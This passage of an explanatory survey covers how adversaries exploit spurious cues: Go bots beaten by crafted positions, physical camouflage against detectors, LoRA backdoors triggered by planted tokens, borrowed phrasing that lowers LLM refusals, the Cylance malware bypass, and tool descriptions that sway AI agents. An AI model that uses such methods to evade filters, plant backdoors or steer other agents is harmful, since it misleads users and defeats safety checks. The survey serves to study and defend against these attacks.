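On this account, the running total is a spurious cue. It agrees with the truth in nearly every training game, and the adversary creates a game in which it doesn't. Wu estimates that dangerous large rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, whereas about one in 85 of the bird classifier's training images showed a waterbird on land. The rarer the exceptions, the less a model gains by learning the correct rule. In the earlier hypothetical, if the core rule saved one bit on only one example in a thousand, the learner would need ten million examples to prefer it, instead of 100,000.

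Wu's account is probably incomplete, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer also misjudged rings, even though a transformer can compare distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause instead, since a program that practises only against itself may never explore positions that both sides avoid.

Another attack exploits a clearer example of a spurious cue. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries won 91 percent of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version of KataGo by inducing it to give away two stones. KataGo needed to capture one stone back, but Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position, and the adversary had arranged the board so that this rule blocked the recapture. The same shape appears in ordinary games, where the rule rarely matters and giving away the stones is harmless. The network seems to have learned that the shape is safe,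 even though one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

Gleave and colleagues also had the robot victims play opponents that moved at random or lay lifeless, which the victims had never met in training either. These opponents won less than 1 percent of the time in the running game and in sumo, but 30 to 50 percent of the time in the penalty shootout. Unfamiliarity alone was therefore enough to cause some failures in the shootout, while in the other games the adversary had to find particular postures.

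A defender needs to know which kind of failure they face, because training on examples covers some kinds better than others. If a bird classifier relies on backgrounds, the defender can list many backgrounds and train it on birds in front of each. A Go board allows too many rings of stones to list, and training KataGo on some of them did not protect it from the rest.

### Viewpoint and placement

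People photograph most objects from a few familiar angles, so a model may learn the usual view along with the object itself. A duck's bill and feet, for example, may be hard to make out from directly above. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) treats failures under unusual viewpoints as "natural adversarial samples", in contrast to designed patches, which are rare outside the laboratory. A seller can deliberately choose such a view, just as an adversary can choose the rotation of an image that a model handles worst.

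An adversary can also place a real object in the scene. The experiments with tennis balls and traffic lights simulated this by digitally pasting one picture into another. A physical object has to work despite changes in camera position, apparent size and lighting.

The same difficulty applies to printed patterns. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) describes posters and stickers designed to make a classifier misread real road signs from various distances and angles. In one trial, a classifier misread the sign in 87.5 percent of the video frames examined. To make a pattern this reliable, an adversary optimises it over many conditions at once:

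$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[L(f(t(x+\delta)), y)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern on the object $x$, $t$ is one combination of viewpoint, distance and light, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the range of combinations the adversary prepares for. The adversary chooses $\delta$ but often cannot choose $t$. If conditions in the field fall outside $\mathcal{T}$, this natural shift makes the pattern less effective, much as the bird classifier becomes less accurate when ducks appear on lawns.

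*Targeted View-Invariant Adversarial Perturbations for 3D Object Recognition* (2024) shows this effect on computer-rendered objects. Patterns optimised on one set of images were much weaker on another, but even at the least effective setting the classifier gave the true label an average probability of only 8 percent. *VIPA* (2026) applies the idea to real objects by projecting a pattern of light onto them. Because its developers optimised the pattern over several views together, it also fooled various classifiers from other viewpoints.

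### Camouflage and decoys

Ordinary camouflage hides an object from people as well as software. A net over a truck hides the features that identify it, so a detector can miss the truck without relying on spurious cues. A pattern optimised against a detector instead changes the colours and textures that the detector uses, but leaves the truck immediately recognisable to a person.

Many such patterns are conspicuous. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that people can often spot and remove them. Only 20 of the 48 physical attacks it surveyed emphasized looking natural. A garish pattern may work against an unattended camera, but it could make a vehicle easier to find if a person is also watching the screen.

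Recent vehicle tests show that optimised patterns can work on physical objects, though usually small ones. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that printed film on a 1:18 scale car achieved success rates of 66 to 73 percent against three groups of models. In simulation, the pattern, which was designed for an SUV, also worked on a sports car and a minibus.

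Unlike camouflage, which makes a detector miss something, a decoy makes it report something that isn't there. An inflatable tank with a heater inside copies several features of a real tank and may fool people too. A flat aircraft silhouette painted on an airfield copies only the outline, so it works best on a detector that relies heavily on outlines or on the tarmac where aircraft usually stand.

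It is difficult to tell from pictures whether a wartime measure of this kind exploits an AI system. A satellite image of tyres laid across the wings of a parked aircraft confirms only that someone put them there. The crew might have wanted to confuse a drone's image recognition, mislead a human analyst or shield the wings from blast. Even a statement of their purpose would not show that the tyres worked. Showing that would require either a test of the drone's detector on the same aircraft with and without tyres, or records of how drones behaved in both cases. Repeating the test with a different covering of the same size would show whether the tyres exploited a particular cue or simply hid part of the wing.

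### Distance, light, motion and extra sensors

Lighting alone can determine whether a pattern works. *R-PGA* (2026) compares several published camouflage patterns on a 1:24 scale model car, with about 1,200 photographs of each. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many cars the detector finds with how many false alarms it raises. A low score means the camouflage worked.

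| Pattern on the car | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| DTA | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| GCAC | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| ACTIVE | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| R-PGA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Camouflage patterns can become less effective when the lighting changes, which a test under a single lighting condition would not show. In normal light, the GCAC pattern protects almost as well as the best ones, but in low light it gives little protection, and DTA gives almost none. The R-PGA pattern, designed to cope with changes in lighting, holds up best, though it is also weaker outside normal light.

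Distance matters because a camera records less detail of a faraway object. In this experiment, the camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from the model, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car. In the same camera's image, a car 120 metres away would be a tenth as wide as one 12 metres away and cover a hundredth as many pixels, so the finer parts of a pattern would blur together. A drone with a zoom lens could recover the detail, but the viewing angle and light would keep changing. *VFACamou* (2026), which presents wearable patterns meant to hide people from drones, says that many earlier patterns fail when the viewpoint changes.

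Motion gives the detector repeated looks at the same object, so the arithmetic of retries now favours the defender. Take the 87.5 percent of frames in which the classifier misread the road sign, and suppose for simplicity that errors in different frames are independent. The chance that it misreads all of 11 frames is

$$0.875^{11} \approx 23\%$$

If errors in the 11 frames were independent, a system that needs only one correct reading to act would usually escape the attack, while one that takes a majority vote would be wrong more than 99 percent of the time. In reality, errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so extra frames help less than this suggests. The success rate per frame is therefore not enough on its own to estimate how often a vehicle would ignore the sign.

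A second sensor helps if the pattern does not affect it. For example, paint that confuses a camera may not hide an engine's heat. Suppose that camouflage hides a truck from a camera 70 percent of the time and from a thermal sensor 10 percent of the time, independently. If a detection by either sensor raises the alarm, the truck escapes only 7 percent of the time. But that rule makes decoys more effective. A decoy that fools the camera 70 percent of the time and the thermal sensor 10 percent of the time sets off the alarm 73 percent of the time. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces this to 7 percent, but then the camouflaged truck escapes 73 percent of the time, so the defender has to decide whether false alarms or missed trucks are worse.

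Laboratory tests usually leave out much of this variation. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) also used 1:24 model cars for its real-world tests. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) placed a 3D-printed car 18 centimetres long in front of projected scenes in near darkness, and used too few images to calculate a reliable average precision. The pattern tested on the 1:18 model worked less well on it than in simulation. Its developers think the main reason is that the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. Camouflage could work even less well on a muddy, full-sized car on a road.

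Researchers also often know more about the detector than a real adversary would. Someone hiding from a military drone, for example, may not know which detector it carries. The R-PGA comparison measured success against YOLOv3, a public detector from 2018, and the gradient calibration study optimised its patterns with full access to YOLOv3.

These reasons for caution matter less where the adversary can control the conditions. A camera at a building's entrance has a fixed position, steady light and a predictable distance to each visitor. An intruder who can rehearse in a similar room may succeed nearly as often as attacks do in the laboratory.

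## Wording, formatting and metadata in text models and security filters

The form of an input can predict the right answer, as a photograph's background can. Questions about geography tend to follow certain sentence patterns, and ordinary emails share vocabulary that spam lacks. A model can learn these cues instead of what a text means or what a program does. Whoever writes the input controls most of its form, so an adversary can often change the cues with almost no effort.

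### Sentence patterns

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a cue that few writers would notice, the order of the parts of speech in a sentence. A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that appears often in training data. "Where is Paris located?", for example, consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle. A template $\tau$ becomes a spurious cue for a subject area, or domain, $d$ when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

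$$P(\tau \mid d) \gg P(\tau)$$

A model trained on this pattern mainly in questions about countries may name a country whenever the pattern appears, whatever the words mean. Shaib and colleagues tested for this with five variants of each prompt.

| Variant | Example | Template | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Kept | Kept |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Kept | Kept |
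| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Kept | Broken |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Kept | Broken |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Changed | Kept |

A trained model answered "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". A model that relied on meaning would have no reason to give that answer to the antonym and disfluent variants.

For their main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of the open language model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples made from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact had its own template, with neutral wording that gave no hint of the subject. They then tested the models on the facts, using either the facts' own template or one from another domain. Each cell below gives the share of correct answers in the two cases.

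| Variant | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonym | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonym | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

With the exact wording, a template from another domain lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 percentage points. Within a domain, the models did almost as well on antonyms as on synonyms, so the template mattered more than the meaning of the words around the name. The models usually failed on complete nonsense, so the Paris answer is an extreme case. Simple memorisation cannot explain the results, because a model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France would give the same answer in any template.

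The larger models depended on the template at least as much as the smaller ones. They handled paraphrases better within a domain, but the 13-billion-parameter model lost most of that advantage outside it.

This dataset tied every kind of fact to a single template, a much stronger link than ordinary text contains. Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested existing models on FlanV2, a public collection of training tasks written in fixed templates. For each example, they classed a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with it and as cross-domain otherwise, and then replaced words with synonyms. When judging the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 69 percent in-domain and 36 percent cross-domain, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 100 and 44 percent. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33 percent on both.

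These results are weaker evidence than the OLMo-2 experiment. Sorting templates by whether the model succeeded would produce some gap even without a spurious cue, because a synonymous version of a wording that failed will probably fail too. Shaib and colleagues also call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative, because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

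They also found that phrasing borrowed from another domain can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request. An adversary can look for a useful sentence pattern by trial and error, as with prompt formats.

### Spurious tokens in fine-tuning data

The author of a prompt can exploit only the cues that a model has already learned, but a supplier of training data can create new ones. Companies often fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on examples of their own task. A popular and cheap method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns a correction to it:

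$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter has 8,192.

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, planted a single token, such as a date, in every training text of one class. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. After fine-tuning, they added such a token to all 25,000 test texts, whatever their true class.

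| Fine-tuning data | Texts assigned to class 0 | Texts assigned to class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted token | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Token planted in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Token planted in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

One token per text was therefore enough to make the model assign about 98 percent or more of texts to the chosen class. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), an undergraduate thesis that extends the work, reports that the dates varied from text to text. The model had learned to associate any date with the class. Country names and web-page markup also worked, and the token's position in the text made little difference.

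Whoever supplies the training data can pair a token with a label, then later get that label by putting the token in an input. This is a backdoor whose trigger looks like ordinary text. The customer may not notice it, because when only one token per text is involved, accuracy on texts without the token stays about the same. An honest supplier can create the same weakness by leaving stray markup in one class of documents, and anyone who discovers the link can exploit it.

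The supplier may provide a finished adapter instead of data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in adapters. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often deploy them after at most a quick check.

**Adapter rank and model size.** To measure how much a model relied on the planted tokens, Mateos Salles and colleagues compared its accuracy on ordinary test texts with its accuracy on texts where the tokens still accompanied the right class. When they planted one token in each affected text, a higher adapter rank usually widened this gap. When they planted tokens amounting to 10 percent of the text's length in half of the texts, a higher rank usually narrowed it. The table shows the gap in percentage points for heavy planting in film reviews.

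| Model | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-xs (22 million parameters) | 20.1 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| OpenELM (270 million) | 18.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| OpenELM (3 billion) | 8.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Mateos Salles explains the reversal by how much capacity each rule needs. A planted token shifts the model's internal representation in roughly one direction, which even a rank-1 adapter can capture, while understanding a review takes several. With light planting, the extra capacity of a higher-rank adapter mainly sharpens the model's response to the token. With heavy planting, the token alone no longer accounts for the training labels, and the model uses the extra capacity to learn from the review's meaning. Mateos Salles does not present this as a proof, and there are exceptions, such as one model with lightly planted dates in which the gap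 shrank slightly as the rank rose.

Larger models mostly had smaller gaps, but one with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12.3 points. The gap can understate an adversary's control. If a model is right on 95 percent of ordinary reviews, a token that signals the correct class can raise its accuracy by at most five points, even if the token determines every answer. A small gap for Llama 3 therefore doesn't show that the model would resist a token placed in a text of the opposite class.

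**Cleaning the data.** Paraphrasing the training texts with a language model reduced the success rate of such manipulation from 50.1 to 18.8 percent. But a paraphraser tends to keep words that could carry meaning. When "Aquamarine" appeared at the end of a negative review, the paraphraser treated it as the film's title. Mateos Salles then selected cases in which more than 75 percent of the planted tokens had survived and fine-tuned a small model on the paraphrased texts. Adding tokens for the opposite class to the test texts changed 62 to 85 percent of predictions. Grammar correctors removed even fewer tokens than paraphrasing.

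A defender can also check how much each token reveals about the label. The remaining uncertainty, in bits, is the conditional entropy

$$H(y \mid t) = -\sum_y P(y \mid t)\,\log_2 P(y \mid t)$$

With two equally common classes, an uninformative token leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the class, and a token that appears with one class 98 percent of the time leaves about 0.14 bits. The check cannot distinguish a planted date from an informative word such as "dreadful", so a person has to review the results. It could also miss a cue made of many different dates, each too rare to stand out.

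### Benign words in spam and abusive text

Spammers exploited word cues long before large language models existed. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek examined the practice of adding words typical of legitimate email to spam, which they called one of spammers' most common techniques. The sender has complete control over the added words, and the advertisement remains readable.

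A naive Bayes filter, a standard type at the time, shows why the technique can work. It scores a message by adding up separate evidence from each word $w_i$:

$$\text{score} = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log_2 \frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

Suppose the filter blocks every message with a score above 0, and an advertisement scores 8. Adding a word that is four times as common in legitimate email as in spam lowers the score by 2, so four such words bring it to 0 and the message gets through. The filter cannot detect that the added words are unrelated to the rest of the message.

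A word that is equally common in spam and legitimate email doesn't affect the filter's score, so the spammer has to choose words carefully. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Lowd and Meek showed that adding random or common words was ineffective against a naive Bayes filter. They distinguished passive attacks, in which the spammer gets no feedback from the filter, from active attacks, in which the spammer does. Feedback lets a spammer find useful words by trial and error.

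*All You Need is "Love"* (2018) showed that adding benign words to abusive text could mislead hate-speech detectors. Again, the writer controls the cue, and readers still see the abuse. The paper demonstrates the attack but does not document what abusive users do.

More recent detectors are also vulnerable to altered wording. The best method developed in Kahu and Ahuja's *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) got 86.8 percent of hateful texts past deep-learning detectors, without access to the detectors' internals and with minimal change to the meaning. This figure reflects more than reliance on benign words, because disguising an abusive word hides a core feature from the detector, whereas adding a friendly word leaves the abuse visible but outweighs it.

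### Video-game text in malware

In 2019, researchers at the Australian security company Skylight Cyber found a similar weakness in Cylance's AI-based malware detector. The detector relied heavily on the text strings inside a program and was strongly biased in favour of one video game, which Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) identifies as Rocket League. When the researchers added text from the game to malicious files, the detector classified most of them as harmless. They reported that text from other games, such as Fortnite, worked just as well.

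TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the bypass worked for all ten of the most prominent malicious programs of May 2019 and for close to 90 percent of a larger sample of 384. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, put the success rate at about 85 percent and noted that Cylance had measured 50 percent in its own tests.

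Even the lower figure is serious, since an adversary can add the same text to another file if the first one fails. CERT/CC judged that an attack would take little effort because an unsophisticated attacker could use any malicious program they had without rewriting it.

The researchers exploited a commercial product, but these reports describe tests, not criminal use. SC Media attributes the bias to Cylance's programmers, who had put certain game files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to stop false alarms. If so, the fix for false alarms created the vulnerability. Ordinary testing would have favoured the fix, because far more people play the game than use its text to disguise malware. Skylight Cyber reported in September 2019 that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

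### Cues from the way datasets were made

Cylance's detector could pick up a misleading cue without anyone at the company choosing it, and so can detectors that learn from public datasets. Three research teams reported such cues in 2026.

| Detector | Cue | Who can change it | What the research showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake voices | Silence around the speech | Anyone who makes or edits the recording | Changing the cue caused errors in the laboratory |
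| Encrypted traffic | Addresses, ports, server names and timestamps | The sender or the server's operator, within limits | Reliance only |
| Malicious prompts | Signs of which dataset a prompt came from | The author of the prompt | Signs of reliance only |

**Fake voices.** Voice-spoofing detectors try to tell real speech from synthetic speech. In some standard datasets, real and fake recordings differ systematically in their silent stretches, which have nothing to do with how a voice sounds. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) added four seconds of silence to recordings to test whether detectors used this difference. The table shows the results when they added the silence only to the end of fake recordings. The scores are detection costs, which combine missed fakes with false alarms. The second column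 of scores is calculated from the relative increases the team reported.

| Training recordings | Cost without added silence | Cost with silence added to fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 dataset, silence left in | 0.004 | about 0.18 |
| 2019 dataset, silence sometimes trimmed | 0.203 | about 0.28 |
| Two datasets, silence left in | 0.006 | about 0.03 |
| Two datasets, silence sometimes trimmed | 0.261 | about 0.20 |

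For the detector in the first row, the cost rose about 45-fold. The researchers changed only the fakes and kept the decision threshold fixed, so the whole increase came from additional fakes that the detector accepted as real. Adding silence at the start of the recording had an even larger effect, but that result is harder to interpret because the detectors processed only about four seconds of audio, and the silence may have pushed out most of the speech.

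Training on a second dataset reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because real and fake recordings in the new training data differed in the same way. Trimming silence during training made the detectors much less sensitive to the cue. Rubio and colleagues acknowledge that this made overall performance considerably worse, although these detectors were also trained with added noise, echoes and other changes that may have contributed.

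Trimming the silence looks less attractive in absolute costs than in relative ones, because each untrimmed detector had a lower cost than its trimmed counterpart even with the added silence. A company that expected only these recordings and this one change would do better to leave the silence in. But the trimmed detectors held up better on other datasets, and an adversary might find a more effective change than adding a fixed four seconds of silence.

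Network operators use classifiers to identify which application or malicious program produced encrypted traffic. The content is unreadable, so the classifiers rely on metadata such as addresses and timing. If a research team records traffic through a different small set of servers for each application, the address alone can reveal the label.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, looked for such cues in 19 public datasets. They ranked each metadata field $X$ by its adjusted mutual information with the label $Y$:

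$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(X;Y) - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}$$

Here $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, $H$ is the uncertainty of each on its own, and the expected value is the reduction that chance alone would produce. A score near 1 means the field is almost enough to identify the label. Addresses and ports ranked near the top for all three tasks the team studied, which were classifying VPN traffic, malware and applications.

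A high score shows only that a cue is available, so the team also hid fields from trained classifiers to test whether they used them. Replacing addresses and ports with zeros lowered the accuracy of NetMamba, a leading classifier, by about 1 to 5 percentage points on five datasets. On a sixth dataset, which contained ransomware traffic, its accuracy fell from 39 to 29 percent.

Most of these drops are modest, but an adversary who sets a cue to a misleading value could cause more errors than hiding the cue does, as in the earlier toy example. Wang and colleagues did not test an adversary, so they showed reliance but not exploitation.

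An adversary also has less freedom to alter network traffic than a text message. A malware operator can move to another server, but the new address still has to lead to a working one. Some fields change even without an adversary. The TCP window size, which tells the sender how much data the receiver will accept, was distributed very differently on a slow, unreliable network than on a fast one. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against removing every suspicious field in every setting. For example, a server's name may be more useful for identifying an ordinary application than malware whose operators keep changing the name.

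**Malicious prompts.** Companies also use classifiers to catch prompts that try to misuse or hijack a language model. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained such classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from, for instance from the layout of an email.

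Fomin compared the usual test, which uses new prompts from familiar datasets, with one that holds out a whole dataset at a time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that the classifier ranked a random malicious prompt above a random benign one fell from 0.996 on the usual test to 0.912 on the held-out datasets. Across four language models, the usual test overstated performance by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

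To find features that depended on particular datasets, Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset $i$ in turn and checked how much of each feature's weight $w_j$ remained in the worst case:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28 percent) kept no more than half their weight in the classifier based on Llama, and 22 (44 percent) did in the one based on Gemma 3 27B. Yet removing all 14 from the Llama classifier changed its score by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between the two tests.

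Holding out a dataset produces a natural shift, and Fomin notes that a classifier with a small gap under that shift may still fail against a prompt designed to evade it. An attacker could try to make a malicious prompt resemble those in a benign dataset, but the experiment did not test this. Because many features carry overlapping information, the attacker might have to imitate the dataset's whole style rather than change one phrase.

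## AI judges, shopping agents and rankers

Language models can assess how good something is or which of several options is best, whereas spam filters and malware detectors decide whether to let something through. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. It may score one item, compare two or rank a longer list (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*). A high score can bring a seller money, an applicant an interview or a software developer prestige, and the person who stands to gain usually writes much of what the judge reads.

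Shopping is the clearest commercial case. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, cite an Adobe estimate that traffic from generative AI tools to US retail sites grew almost eightfold in the year to the 2025 holiday season, though from a small base. Amazon's assistant can buy any of tens of millions of products from other merchants' sites for customers. Retailers already edit their websites to appear more often in AI recommendations.

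### Where a product sits on the page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to test what sways AI shoppers. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste or staplers, in two rows of four. A model received a screenshot and had to pick a good product for a typical person. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories, adding labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random and varying the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also placed the products in random positions, so a product's own appeal cannot explain why it sold better in one position than in another.

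They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying how people choose among options. It gives product $j$ on page $i$ an attractiveness of

$$V_{ij} = \beta_{\text{pos}} \cdot x_{ij} + \beta_{\text{tag}} \cdot t_{ij} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_{\text{rating}}\,\text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_{\text{rev}} \ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \theta_j$$

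where $x_{ij}$ records the row and column, $t_{ij}$ records the labels, and $\theta_j$ is the product's own appeal. The probability that the model picks the product is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_{ik}}}$$

The table applies the study's estimates to a page of eight identical products. If position made no difference, every share would be 12.5 percent.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
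|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| Top row, second | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| Top row, third | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Top row, fourth | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Bottom row, first | 3.4% | 13.1% | 9.3% |
| Bottom row, second | 7.9% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Bottom row, third | 6.9% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Bottom row, fourth | 4.5% | 4.3% | 12.1% |

All three models favour products in the top row, but their column preferences differ. GPT-4.1 picks products in the top left corner far more often than products anywhere else, while Claude Sonnet 4 picks them slightly less often than average.

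The same estimates show what a position is worth in money. A seller who moves from the bottom row to the top can multiply the price by

$$m = e^{\beta_{\text{row}} / |\beta_{\text{price}}|}$$

before losing the advantage. That comes to 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the first two models, in other words, the better row is worth about a doubling of the price.

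On a real site, a high position may signal quality, because shops have reason to put popular products first. Here the order was random, so it carried no information. Telling the models to ignore position did not substantially reduce the effect. Replacing the screenshot with a plain text list did not either, so the cause is not simply how the models process images.

A seller's knowledge of these preferences can also go out of date. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, and the official release favoured the top row.

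Sellers usually cannot choose their position, but they can often pay for a better one. Paid placements carry a "Sponsored" label, which cut a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent, depending on the model. The "Overall Pick" label raised it from 10 percent to 19.9 percent with GPT-4.1, 24.3 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 42.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The platform decides which products get that label, but sellers mostly control their product descriptions.

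### Useful information or a quirk

Allouah and colleagues also tested what a seller could gain by rewriting a product description. They picked one product in each category and gave a second AI model a screenshot of the page, the product's features and every competitor's market share. This AI seller rewrote the description to appeal to the AI buyer, with instructions not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. They then repeated the same 200 shopping trials with the new description.

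The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. The Claude average is the least certain, because it is only about twice its standard error. The change was statistically significant in only 6 of the 24 combinations of category and buyer, where it ranged from 9 to almost 24 points. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 at the usual threshold. Each rewrite was a single attempt, and a real seller could keep trying.

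These gains do not show that the AI seller exploited anything, because the experiment did not separate rewrites that exploited a quirk from rewrites that added useful information. A rewrite exploits a quirk only if it changes the choice without telling the buyer anything relevant. If the old description of a phone cover did not mention that it fits a wireless charger, adding that fact helps the buyer as well as the seller.

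Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) came closer in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. If $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the model picks the product at a price premium of $g$, the sentence is worth

$$\text{PE} = \inf\{\,g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}$$

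which is the smallest premium that cancels its effect. Each product appeared first in half of the trials, to balance out any preference for the first option. The results below are for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

| Wording on the favoured product | Does it add information? | Premium it offsets |
|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | Yes, if true | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | Yes, if true | 19.8% |
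| "Only a few left in stock." | Not about quality | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", when the rival's listing has "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | No, the two facts are the same | 22.3% |
| A percentage instead of the equivalent fraction | No | 0.0% |

The fourth row is the best evidence of a quirk, because both listings give the same return rate, yet the cheerful wording offsets a price difference of more than a fifth. People fall for this kind of framing too, but a buyer doesn't benefit when an assistant shares this weakness.

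The same wording has less effect on some models. It was worth 7.6 percent with Claude Sonnet, 1.6 percent with GPT-4o mini and nothing with Llama-3.3-70B. Buecheler and colleagues tested only one version of the sentence, on six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, so the exact figures matter less than the differences between cues.

Sales figures do carry information for a buyer, but the agent in this experiment had no way to check them and relied on a claim that any seller can type at no cost. The relevance of a recommendation did affect GPT-4o's choices. On a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for one from suitable experts.

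Buecheler and colleagues also found a much smaller position effect than Allouah's team. For price-sensitive models, the first slot was worth at most 3.2 percent, probably because the two products were otherwise identical, so even a small price difference was decisive. Position can affect the choice more when eight products differ in many ways.

Sellers can influence deployed AI systems as well as laboratory ones. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which specially written web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors'. As more sellers used this tactic, recommendation rates fell for all products.

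### Tools that attract AI agents

AI agents choose among tools as well as products. A tool is software that the agent can call, for example to look up the weather or book a flight. The agent generally picks a tool by reading the developer's description of it, so developers whose tools compete for use have a reason to polish that text.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models a request and two copies of a suitable tool that differed only in their descriptions and a suffix on the name. They ran every request with the tools in both orders, because order strongly affected which one the models chose. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80 percent of cases and the second in 14 percent.

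The table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the tool with the edited description as the one with the original.

| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| An example of how to use the tool | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| "Developed by Google." | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "This is the most effective function for this purpose." | 4.4 | 3.2 |
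| The same claim, plus a line that the function should be called whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |

Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 for both models.

The wording in the last row comes close to prompt injection because it instructs the agent. The row above it contains only a boast, and that alone more than tripled the tool's relative use. A usage example is the most helpful addition for calling the tool correctly, but it had far less effect on use. In a direct comparison across ten models, the models correctly used the tool with assertive wording in 70 percent of cases and the tool with a usage example in 16 percent.

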